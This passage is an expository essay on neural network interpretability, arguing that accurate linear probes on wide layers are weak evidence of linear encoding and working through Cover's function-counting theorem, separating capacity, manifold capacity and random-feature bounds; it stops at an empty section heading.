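# Why linear separability in high-dimensional activations is weak evidence of linear encoding

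## Linear probes and two meanings of "linear"

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal state. The network processes the input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called the activation. The length of that vector, d, is the width of the layer, and in large language models it is in the thousands. Single entries seldom have an obvious meaning. A probe combines all of them to predict, for example, whether a film review is favourable, whether a noun is plural or where an object lies in a picture. Such properties are called factors of the input.

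When a linear probe predicts a factor accurately, its accuracy directly shows only that some weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the factor. Researchers often conclude that the network represents the factor as a direction in the space of activations, but that requires a second claim, that every activation contains the factor's value multiplied by the same fixed vector. In a wide layer, weighted sums can recover many factors that have no such vector.

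### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it and record the activation h at a chosen layer. On one part of these examples they fit a weight vector w and a number b, which sets the threshold, so that the score

w·h + b

comes out positive for inputs that have the factor and negative for inputs that lack it. The equation w·h + b = 0 describes a hyperplane, the counterpart in d dimensions of a line on a page, and the sign of the score tells on which side of it an activation lies. For a factor with several classes, each class has its own weights, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then apply the same w and b to examples that they held out of the fitting, and report the accuracy there. For a numerical factor they usually report R², the share of the factor's variance that the predictions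 account for.

The held-out examples matter because a probe has as many weights as the layer has dimensions, and a hyperplane in a high-dimensional space can separate any labelling of few enough points. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, noted that the first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, hold a few million numbers per image, and that a probe that merely overfits them measures nothing. Good accuracy on held-out examples rules out such overfitting and shows that w and b work on new inputs of the same sort, but it doesn't show why they work.

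Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers, with one small increase along the way. The steady improvement before the last layer was surprising because training directly encourages linear separability only at that layer.

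The method is slightly older than this use of the word "probe". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight looked for syntax in the hidden states of a neural translation system, which lacked the explicit grammatical component of its predecessors. Work on sentence embeddings then established the method's standard form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probing as one of the simplest and most widely used methods for extracting concepts from language models. Belinkov found that researchers took a good score as a sign of a representation's "quality", its "readability" or the "extractability" of information, often without defining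 these terms.

### Readout and encoding in symbols

Write z(x) for the value of a factor on input x, and h(x) for the activation. A linear readout of z is a pair w, b with

w·h(x) + b ≈ z(x)

for all the inputs under study. For a yes/no factor it is enough that the score falls on the correct side of zero. If a readout exists, the factor is linearly decodable. The condition constrains a single number computed from h, and leaves everything else about the activation free.

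A linear encoding of z is a statement about the whole vector:

h(x) = z(x)·v + r(x)

Here v is a fixed vector, and the remainder r(x) depends only on the other factors. So if two inputs differ only in z, by one unit, their activations differ by v, whatever values the other factors take. Real networks could satisfy this only approximately, so in practice the claim is that the shift is nearly the same vector for every such pair.

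The linear representation hypothesis applies the same idea to all the features of an input at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the version in which the activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each feature's value multiplies that feature's own direction. The features themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) formalises the hypothesis and adds that the features far outnumber the dimensions and that only a few are active on any one input. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition.

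The vector that reads out a feature can point in a different direction from the vector that encodes it. Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes "mentions a cat" along (1, 0) and "is happy" along (1, 1). The weights that read out the cat feature are then (1, −1), which give 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy direction. These weights point 45 degrees away from the direction that encodes the feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the two directions can even be almost perpendicular. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give another reason to distinguish the two vectors. If someone multiplies one coordinate of the activation by ten and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. The encoding vector's entry in that coordinate grows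 tenfold, while the readout's weight shrinks to a tenth.

Linear encoding is usually the stronger property, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a feature accurately. In superposition, other active features interfere with the probe's weighted sum. If at most k of m features are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a width that grows roughly in proportion to k. Garg and colleagues show that linear readout of every feature needs a width that grows roughly with k². This difficulty disappears when there are only a few factors along independent directions.

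Separability on its own is also of limited use to the network's later layers. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe separation by a hyperplane as the standard but weak definition of linear representation, because the gap between the two classes may be arbitrarily small. Two features can both be separable while no single further layer makes their conjunction ("both are true") separable. They therefore require the readout to return a value within a small error of 0 or 1 on every input. This is still a condition on the readout, but a following layer can compute with the result.

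### The square and the cube

Two yes/no features, A and B, are enough to show the difference between readout and encoding. Their XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of them is true. If a layer encodes A along one axis and B along another, the four kinds of input lie at the corners of a square. If the layer also has a third coordinate for the XOR, they lie at four of the eight corners of a cube.

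| A | B | XOR | On the square | In the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

On the square, the two corners where the XOR is true are diagonally opposite, and no line separates them from the other two. Any linear score has the same total over one diagonal as over the other, but a separating line would give positive scores at both ends of one diagonal and negative scores at both ends of the other, so the totals would differ. In the cube, the horizontal plane at height one half separates the two pairs.

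The third coordinate, however, breaks the linear encoding of A. On the square, switching A on moves the activation by (1, 0) whether B is true or false, so the layer linearly encodes A. In the cube, switching A on moves the activation by (1, 0, 1) when B is false and by (1, 0, −1) when B is true. These two shifts are at right angles, so no single vector stands for A any more. A probe for A still scores 100%, because the first coordinate alone gives the value of A. The encoding breaks because of the interaction component, the part of the activation that depends on the combination of A and B and on neither alone.

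Neuroscientists use the same picture. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with stimuli that vary in shape and colour, and contrasts the flat square with points scattered in three dimensions. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons with random sensitivities to colour, shape and their XOR. Linear decoders recovered all three variables from the simulated population. But a decoder trained on a variable under one set of conditions did no better than chance under another, as expected from the right angle in the cube. In their recordings from monkeys, all three variables were decodable early in the learning of an XOR rule. With practice, decoding of colour and shape weakened, while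 decoding of the XOR held steady.

However, the points in the cube do form a linear representation if the XOR counts as a feature in its own right, with its own axis. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Lee and colleagues recount a real example from the board game Othello. Linear probes on a network trained on Othello moves were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Whether a piece is white is the XOR of "it belongs to the player to move" and "Black is to move".

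### Four demands on a "representation"

Authors who write that a network represents a factor may have any of several properties in mind.

- Decodability: a probe recovers the factor from the activation.
- Parallel differences: pairs of inputs that differ only in the factor, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, have activations that differ in the same direction.
- Dominance of the variance: the factor accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, build this into their definition of a "linear world model".
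- Use: the network's output depends on the factor's trace in the activation, which researchers test by altering the activation.

These properties do not always occur together. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a robot-control network for the fraction of a task still to be done and obtained an R² of 0.95. They then changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, but kept the camera images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably depended on the images alone. A second probe, trained at a deeper layer on data that included swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. When the researchers shifted activations along the original probe's direction, the robot's actions did not change as they should have if the network used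 that signal.

### What makes evidence weak

Evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio for an accurate probe is the chance of finding one if the network linearly encodes the factor, divided by the chance if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds of linear encoding by this ratio gives the new odds, so an accurate probe is weak evidence when the ratio is only a little above 1.

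Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an accurate probe is 0.9 with linear encoding and 0.6 without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a researcher who began at even odds should raise the probability of linear encoding only to 60%. If the chance without encoding were 0.05, the ratio would be 18 and the same probe would justify about 95%. With the numerator fixed at 0.9, the strength of the evidence depends only on how often probes succeed on factors that the network does not linearly encode. Under the original numbers, a failed probe would be stronger evidence than a successful one, because failure has a chance of 0.1 with encoding and 0.4 without, which would lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

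There are good reasons to think that a probe would often score high even if the factor were not linearly encoded. Kutluozen and colleagues describe two hypotheses that both predict a high score. The factor may dominate the activations, or the layer may be a rich set of nonlinear features in which the factor is readable but accounts for little of the variance. In Alain and Bengio's experiments on handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

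High success rates across many factors also suggest that passing a probe is weak evidence of linear encoding, though how weak depends on how many factors the models linearly encode. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports successful linear decoding in 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases, or 89%, in three language models doing arithmetic. Suppose the models linearly encode half of the cases and all of those pass. Then 635 of the other 810 cases also pass, or 78%, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.3. If the models encode 80% of the cases, the maximum rises to about 2.2. A much higher ratio is possible only if the models encode nearly all the factors that pass, and assuming that would make the probe largely unnecessary.

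## Cover's theorem and the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate

The simplest way for a probe to succeed without a linear encoding is for the network to be wide enough. With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate points that were labelled at random, and Cover's theorem gives the exact number of labellings it can separate.

There are 2^N ways to label N points in d-dimensional space with two classes, and each labelling is called a dichotomy. A hyperplane through the origin separates a dichotomy if some weight vector w makes w·x positive for every point x in one class and negative for every point in the other. Cover's theorem counts the separable dichotomies, assuming only that the points are in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. In the plane, for instance, no two points may lie on the same line through the origin. Under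 this condition, the number of separable dichotomies, C(N, d), is the same wherever the points lie.

The theorem is usually named after the information theorist Thomas Cover, but the count is much older. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli, who extended it to d dimensions later in the century. They count the regions into which N hyperplanes through the origin divide a space. This is equivalent to counting separable dichotomies, because each point x defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, the set of all w with w·x = 0. Moving w across that hyperplane changes only the label of x, so each region corresponds to one separable dichotomy. For example, three points in the plane give three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six sectors,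 so six of the eight dichotomies are separable.

In 1962 Wendel used the same number to find the chance that N random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, named several people who had already applied the count to linear classifiers, and added a new proof, a definition of capacity and a lesser-known result about unseen points.

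### The proof by adding one point

If we add a new point p to N points with C(N, d) separable dichotomies, each dichotomy remains separable for at least one label of p. It remains separable for both labels exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points this way passes through p.

If a separating hyperplane passes through p, tilting it slightly one way or the other puts p on either side and leaves every old point on its original side. Conversely, if one separating vector gives p a positive score and another gives it a negative score, some weighted average of the two gives p a score of zero, so the corresponding hyperplane contains p. This hyperplane still separates the old points in the same way, because the two original vectors agree on which side each old point lies.

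So each old dichotomy contributes one new dichotomy, and those with a separating hyperplane through p contribute a second. How many are there of the latter? The requirement w·p = 0 confines w to a space of d − 1 dimensions, in which only the projections of the old points matter. These are N points in general position in d − 1 dimensions, so the number is C(N, d − 1). This gives the recursion

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

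A single point can go into either class, so C(1, d) = 2, and in zero dimensions nothing is separable, so C(N, 0) = 0. The recursion is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, applies it repeatedly and arrives at the closed form

C(N, d) = 2 · [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1)]

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

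| Points N | All dichotomies | Separable, d = 2 | Separable, d = 3 | Separable, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 32 | 52 |
| 7 | 128 | 14 | 44 | 84 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 58 | 128 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry above it and the one to the left of that. Exactly half of all dichotomies are separable at four points in two dimensions, six in three and eight in four. Dividing the formula by 2^N gives the separable fraction, which equals the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. When N = 2d, the number of tosses is 2d − 1, which is odd, so there are no ties and heads are in the minority exactly half the time.

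Cover therefore proposed 2d, or two random patterns per adjustable weight, as the natural separating capacity of a linear classifier. This confirmed a conjecture by Koford and agreed with experiments by Koford and Brown. Every dichotomy is separable up to N = d, because the equations w·x = y then have a solution for any values of y. For the same reason, a regression probe fits any d numbers perfectly. When N exceeds d, the probe's fit to pure noise declines gradually. An ordinary least-squares probe with a constant term has an expected training R² of d/(N − 1) on random targets, which is still about one half at N = 2d.

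### Four points, and eight thousand

The probe w·h + b has a threshold b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. If we append a constant 1 to every activation, b becomes one more weight, and the probe defines a hyperplane through the origin in d + 1 dimensions. The count of separable labellings for a probe with a threshold therefore uses d + 1 instead of d.

Four points in the plane have C(4, 3) = 14 separable dichotomies out of 16 when a threshold is allowed. If the points are the corners of a square, the missing two are XOR and its complement. If three points form a triangle around the fourth, the missing two are those that label the inner point differently from the other three. Adding one dimension raises the count to C(4, 4) = 16, so every dichotomy is separable. The third coordinate in the previous section's cube was the XOR itself, but almost any four numbers, including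 random ones, would also lift the corners of the square out of a common plane and allow a plane to separate the XOR.

For large N the coin-toss probability approaches a normal distribution. Orhan's approximation simplifies to

separable fraction ≈ Φ((2d − N)/√N)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A layer of width 4,096 plus a threshold gives d = 4,097 and a capacity of 8,194. With 8,000 randomly labelled points the fraction is Φ(2.17), or about 0.985. With 8,400 it is Φ(−2.25), or about 0.01. The change is much more gradual in small spaces. In ten dimensions, where the capacity is 20, a hyperplane separates a random dichotomy of 15 points 91% of the time and one of 25 points 15% of the time. The same proportions at width 4,096 would be about 6,100 and 10,200 points, where the chances are indistinguishable from one and zero.

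Cover extended the count to any d fixed functions of the input, provided that their values are in general position. Circles in the plane are linear in the four functions 1, x, y and x² + y², so they have a capacity of eight points. A layer of a neural network is also a list of d functions of its input, so the capacity of a probe on it depends on d, not on the size of the input. The first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, which gives a probe on them a capacity greater than the roughly 1.3 million images in the network's training set.

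The ratio of sample size to width thus determines whether perfect training accuracy is evidence of anything. With a few thousand labelled examples at width 4,096, a probe can almost certainly separate the training set whether or not the network encodes the factor, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section is 1. With many more than 8,194 examples, perfect separation rules out random labels, but the factor could still be readable without being linearly encoded.

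### Points that could go in either class

Cover's second result concerns a point that was not in the training set. Suppose that a hyperplane separates the training points. The new point is ambiguous if one separating hyperplane would put it in the first class and another would put it in the second. By the argument in the proof, this happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. So if all separable dichotomies of the training set are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is

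C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d)

If N = βd and d grows with β fixed, the ratio C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d) tends to 1 for β up to 2 and to 1/(β − 1) for larger β. When N is well above 2d, each of the last few terms in the binomial sum for C(N, d) is about β − 1 times the one before it, so the sum is almost a geometric series. C(N, d − 1) omits the largest term, which leaves about 1/(β − 1) of the total, or one third at β = 4.

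| Training points at width 4,096 plus threshold | Points per dimension | Chance that a random dichotomy is separable | Ambiguous share of new points, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.95 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 8,194 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 8,400 | 2.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 12,291 | 3 | almost 0 | 0.50 |
| 16,388 | 4 | almost 0 | 0.33 |
| 40,970 | 10 | almost 0 | 0.11 |

Below the capacity, perfect accuracy on the training set therefore places almost no constraint on the label of a new point. At 16,388 training points, a random dichotomy has essentially no chance of being separable, and the rare separable ones still leave the labels of a third of new points undecided. Reducing that share to 1% would take 101 points per dimension, or about 414,000 examples. Cover concluded that the usual intuition that a large training set determines the response to new patterns is misleading when labels are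 assigned at random.

Cover also noted that the calculation omits two things: points of the same category tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes instead of choosing at random among those that fit. Both make real probes more accurate on new data than the table suggests. But neither follows from separability, so we can't predict how a probe will perform on new data from the separability of its training set alone.

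### When activations do not fill the space

Real activations often violate general position. For instance, a language model's embedding layer gives every occurrence of a token the same vector. Identical activations with the same label count as one point, and no hyperplane can separate identical activations with different labels.

The count falls when the points are not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, bound it using r, the dimension of the space that the points span, and s, the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s is at least 1 and less than r, the number of separable dichotomies lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). For example, three points on one line in the plane and a fourth off it, again with a threshold, have s = 2 and r = 3, so the count must lie between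 8 and 14. It is 12, because no line can separate the middle of the three points from the outer two. Eight points in general position in three dimensions have 128 separable dichotomies out of 256, but the eight corners of a cube have only 104, because each face puts four corners in one plane.

If all the activations lie in an r-dimensional subspace and are otherwise in general position, r replaces d and the capacity is 2r. For data made up of several pieces, Häberle and Bölcskei define capacity as the largest N for which almost every set of N points has at least half of its dichotomies separable. They prove that this capacity equals twice the smallest dimension spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. In their simplest case, the points are scattered over two lines through the origin of the plane, and a separating line through the origin can realise only four dichotomies, however many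 points there are.

This definition is cautious because the part of the data with the smallest span determines the capacity of the whole. If activations are in superposition, and each combines at most s features along suitably independent directions, their capacity is 2s whatever the width, because a sample might come entirely from inputs with the same s features. A sample spread over many combinations of features generally has more separable dichotomies than a capacity of 2s implies.

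In Cover's count C(N, d), d is the dimension of the activations' linear span, which can be much larger than the number of ways in which the data vary. For example, suppose the activation is (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)), where t is a single varying number. The activations form a one-dimensional curve, but any d distinct points on it are linearly independent, so the full count C(N, d) applies. A linear probe can therefore separate many labellings of a simple family of inputs if the network maps them to a curved set that spans many dimensions.

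Ambiguity changes in the same way. If the training points and the new point all come from the piece with the smallest span, Cover's formula holds with that span in place of d. But a new point may come from a piece that extends outside the span of the training set. Häberle and Bölcskei show that such a point is almost always ambiguous, however large the training set is. This is because the weights can change along the new direction without changing any training score.

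### Regularisation and margins

Activations rarely lie exactly in a subspace. More often they vary greatly along some directions and slightly along the rest. Cover's count does not depend on this difference, because even tiny noise puts the points in general position and restores the capacity to 2d. However, a hyperplane that relies on the low-variance directions needs very large weights, and most researchers fit probes with regularisation, which penalises large weights.

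For ridge regression, which adds α times the squared length of w to the mean squared error, statisticians define the effective dimension as the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ is the variance of the activations along each direction. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has variance 1 along 100 directions and 0.0001 along the other 3,996. With α = 0.01, the strong directions contribute 99 and the weak ones about 40, so the effective dimension is about 139. This is a better guide than 4,096 to how many random labels such a probe could fit, although doubling it does not give an exact capacity.

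A more exact treatment asks for separation with a margin, so that every point lies at least a set distance from the hyperplane. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, give a formula for this due to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner. For random points and a required margin κ, the inverse of the capacity per dimension is

1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (t − κ)² φ(t) dt, for t from −∞ to κ

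where φ is the standard normal density and α₀ has nothing to do with the ridge penalty. The unit for κ is the typical size of the score that a random hyperplane gives a random point. At κ = 0 the integral is one half, which brings back Cover's two points per dimension. The capacity falls to 0.96 at a margin of 0.5, to 0.52 at a margin of 1 and to 0.20 at a margin of 2. At width 4,096 a probe that must keep a margin of 1 can fit about 2,100 random labels instead of 8,194. This is still more than many probing datasets contain.

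### Clusters and manifolds

Cover's count allows each point to take either label, regardless of the others. In a probing dataset, many activations may come from the same object, sentence template or person, and so share a label. Chung and colleagues model this with manifolds, each of which is the set of all activations that one object produces as its pose, size or lighting varies. The classifier must put each manifold entirely on one side of the hyperplane.

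The capacity then counts manifolds instead of points, and it lies between two extremes. If each manifold shrinks to a single point, the capacity is two per dimension, as before. If each manifold fills an entire flat subspace of D dimensions, which need not pass through the origin, w must be perpendicular to every direction within every manifold. With P manifolds, this uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD in which to separate P points. A typical dichotomy is separable as long as P is below 2(d − PD), so the capacity is 2/(1 + 2D) manifolds per dimension. For ten-dimensional manifolds at width 4,096, the bounds are about 390 and 8,194 manifolds.

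Where a set of manifolds falls between these bounds depends on their size. Chung and colleagues found that general manifolds have nearly the same capacity as balls with a suitably defined radius and dimension. They calculate both from the points on each manifold that determine the separating hyperplane, so variation that doesn't affect the separation contributes little to either. Capacity falls from high to low at a radius proportional to 1/√D, where D is the manifold dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), a later application of the theory, describes this as a trade-off between radius and dimension. Capacity stays constant as long as the radius times √D does, so manifolds with four times the dimension must have half the radius to keep the same capacity.

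*Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2020) extends Cover's argument to groups of points that must share a label. The recursion adds a whole group at each step and averages over the groups' positions. For pairs of unit-length points, the only geometric quantity that matters is Ψ, the fraction of hyperplanes through the origin that leave both points on the same side. The capacity is 2/(3 − 2Ψ) pairs per dimension. Two identical points have Ψ = 1 and a capacity of two pairs per dimension, the same as for single points. Perpendicular points have Ψ = 1/2 and a capacity of one pair, and opposite points have Ψ = 0 and a capacity of two thirds. When Rotondo and colleagues trained perceptrons on random pairs, the formula was accurate to within 1% even in five dimensions.

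Structure of this kind can greatly reduce the effective size of a dataset. For example, 300 objects with 50 views each give 15,000 activations, which is well above the capacity of 8,194 at width 4,096 if each activation is counted separately. But if all views of an object share a label, only the 300 objects count, and 300 is below even the lower bound of 390 for ten-dimensional manifolds. A hyperplane could then separate almost any division of the objects into two classes, including a random one. If the researchers hold out views at random, the held-out views fall into the same clusters as the training views, so the probe may classify them correctly even when the labels are arbitrary, which the test should have ruled out. Holding out all views of some objects avoids this problem.

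### Labels that are not random

Many probed factors are rare, and rare labels are easier to separate. If a small fraction f of the points belongs to the minority class, the capacity for random points grows as 1/(f·|log f|), according to Chung and colleagues. For a factor present in 1% of examples, this is about 20 points per dimension, ten times the usual value. A set of 50,000 examples at width 4,096 may therefore seem large enough to rule out chance separation, while a hyperplane can still separate a randomly chosen 1% from the rest. The advantage disappears for large manifolds, roughly when f times the squared radius is well above 1.

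A more basic objection is that researchers do not probe for random labels. *Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, criticizes Cover's analysis for treating all labellings as equally probable, which "does not hold in practice at all", and calls such theories beautiful but almost useless. This criticism is fair if someone uses the theorem to predict a classifier's error on a real task. Interpreting probes is a narrower use, for which random labels are the right comparison. The theorem gives the training accuracy to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations, and researchers can check that figure on their own data by shuffling the labels.

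Capacity alone cannot explain above-chance accuracy on new inputs. If each new input is labelled by a fresh coin toss, a probe's expected accuracy on new inputs is 50% at any width. If a probe scores 95% on new inputs, and the training and test data share no clusters, its accuracy reflects a real relation between activations and labels. But that relation need not be a linear encoding, because a wide layer of random nonlinear features can also let a linear probe predict many functions of the input on new data.

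## Why random features make nonlinear functions linearly decodable

A probe can be accurate on held-out inputs even if the network learned nothing about the factor. Each unit in a layer computes a nonlinear function of the input, and weighted sums of many different nonlinear functions can approximate many other functions. The weights that approximate the factor depend on the factor and the units, not on which inputs were in the training set, so they also work on new inputs.

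Untrained units are enough to make nonlinear functions linearly decodable. Random features are fixed nonlinear functions of the input whose parameters are drawn at random. A ReLU unit, for example, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose three such units receive two yes/no features, A and B, and have the following random weights, rounded to whole numbers.

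| A | B | Unit 1: ReLU(2A + B − 2) | Unit 2: ReLU(A − B) | Unit 3: ReLU(2B − A) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the units computes the XOR, but unit 2 plus half of unit 3 minus half of unit 1 equals it on every row. A is the sum of units 1 and 2, and B is half the sum of units 1 and 3. As in the cube, three coordinates and a threshold are enough to produce any labelling of the four rows. An unlucky draw can fail, for instance if a unit is zero on every row, but a few extra units make up for it.

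If A and B were the whole input, every new input would repeat one of the four rows, and the readout would never fail. Real inputs also differ in other ways that change the units' values, so a readout needs more units to average out this variation. The number of units it needs depends on the factor.

### Kernels and the kernel norm

Write ψ_ω(x) for the value that a feature with random parameters ω takes on input x. A layer of d such features, drawn independently, has the activation

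h(x) = (ψ_ω₁(x), …, ψ_ω_d(x)) / √d

The dot product of two activations, h(x)·h(x′), is then an average of ψ_ω(x)ψ_ω(x′) over the d features. As d grows, this average approaches its expected value over draws of ω, H(x, x′). H is the kernel of the random features, and it measures how similar the layer's activations are for two inputs.

Kernel methods fit nonlinear functions by comparing each input with the training examples, which is slow for large datasets. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) approximates the kernel with random features instead. For any kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′, it uses features of the form √2·cos(ω·x + θ), with a random phase θ and frequencies ω drawn from the kernel's Fourier transform. The product of a feature's values at x and x′ equals the kernel on average. A linear classifier on 500 of these features had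 a test error of 14.9% on Adult, a dataset with 123 input dimensions, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel method.

Many functions of the input are weighted averages over all possible features:

z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ_ω(x)]

Here E is the average over draws of ω, and β(ω) is the weight on the feature with parameters ω. Several choices of β may give the same z, and the kernel norm of z is the smallest root-mean-square size among them. The norm is large if z relies on features that are rarely drawn. In a second paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), Rahimi and Recht used a stricter condition: β may never exceed a fixed limit. For cosine and sine features, this means the Fourier transform of z must be at most a constant times the probability density from which the frequencies are drawn.

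### How many random features are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues give an explicit bound. Let k be the number of factors that a probe should recover, K an upper limit on the size of ψ_ω(x), and R an upper limit on the kernel norm of each factor. If

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the features, there is a linear readout of all k factors whose mean squared error, added up over the factors, is at most ε. The proof has four steps.

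1. Write each factor as an average over features, z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ_ω(x)], with β chosen so that E[β²] ≤ R².
2. Replace the average by a sample. If unit i gets the weight β(ω_i)/√d, the readout is the mean of the d numbers β(ω_i)·ψ_ω_i(x). They are independent, and each has the expected value z(x).
3. Bound the variance. Each number has a variance of at most E[β²ψ²] ≤ K²R², so their mean has a variance of at most K²R²/d. Averaging over inputs and adding up the factors gives an expected error of at most kK²R²/d.
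4. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with a probability of at most its expected value divided by ε. The error therefore exceeds ε with a probability of at most kK²R²/(dε), which is no more than δ if d satisfies the bound.

For one factor (k = 1) and cosine features (K² = 2), with R² = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 × 2 × 10/(0.01 × 0.05) = 40,000 features.

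In practice, probes need far fewer features than this. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, about 100 random units were enough to recover two factors almost perfectly. The proof sets the weights by a formula, while fitting a probe can find weights that make the units' errors cancel. The proof also uses Markov's inequality, which gives a loose bound. When β has a fixed limit, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* replaces the factor 1/δ with one that grows only with log(1/δ). If that limit is √10, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the requirement from about 24,000 features to 45,000, whereas the Markov bound rises from 40,000 to 2 million.

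The bound shows that a good readout exists, but a researcher still has to find it from labelled examples. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* also shows that, for a readout trained on N examples with d random features, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest loss the allowed functions can reach by an amount of order 1/√N + 1/√d. The paper's experiments used decision stumps as the random features, each testing whether one entry of the input exceeds a random threshold. On three classification datasets, classifiers built from these random stumps were almost as accurate as AdaBoost, which selects its stumps carefully, but they needed more stumps.

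### The price of a factor

The factor enters the bound only through R, so R² acts as the price of making it linearly decodable. For yes/no features we can work this price out by hand. Code true as 1 and false as −1. The product AB is then −1 exactly when the XOR is true, so a readout of AB is also a readout of the XOR. By the addition formulas for sine and cosine, a random cosine unit √2·cos(ω₁A + ω₂B + θ) is the sum of a constant, a multiple of A, a multiple of B and the term c·AB, where

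c = −√2·cos θ·sin ω₁·sin ω₂

To read out AB, a probe can weight each unit in proportion to its c. The AB terms then all have the same sign and add up, while the other terms cancel on average. R² is 1 divided by the average of c². If ω₁ and ω₂ come from a normal distribution with variance ½, that average is about 0.1, so the XOR has an R² of 10, the value in the example above. With only four possible inputs, four random cosine units almost always allow a perfect readout, so the bound of 40,000 is very loose here.

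The same calculation works for m bits. The parity of ℓ bits is the product of their ±1 values, which tells whether an even or odd number of them are false, and XOR is the case of two bits. If the frequencies have variance 1/m, the price of a parity of ℓ bits is

R² = 1 / (s^ℓ·(1 − s)^(m−ℓ)), with s = (1 − e^(−2/m))/2

| Bits in the input | Factor | Price R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one bit | 4.6 |
| 2 | XOR of both bits | 10 |
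| 20 | one bit | 53 |
| 20 | XOR of two bits | 1,060 |
| 20 | parity of three bits | 21,300 |
| 20 | parity of all 20 bits | about 3 × 10²⁶ |

Each additional bit in a parity multiplies the number of random features needed to decode it linearly by about m. With a two-bit input, XOR needs only about twice as many features as a single bit. A 20-bit parity needs more features than any layer could have, although its definition is as short as XOR's.

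### Limits on the polynomial degree

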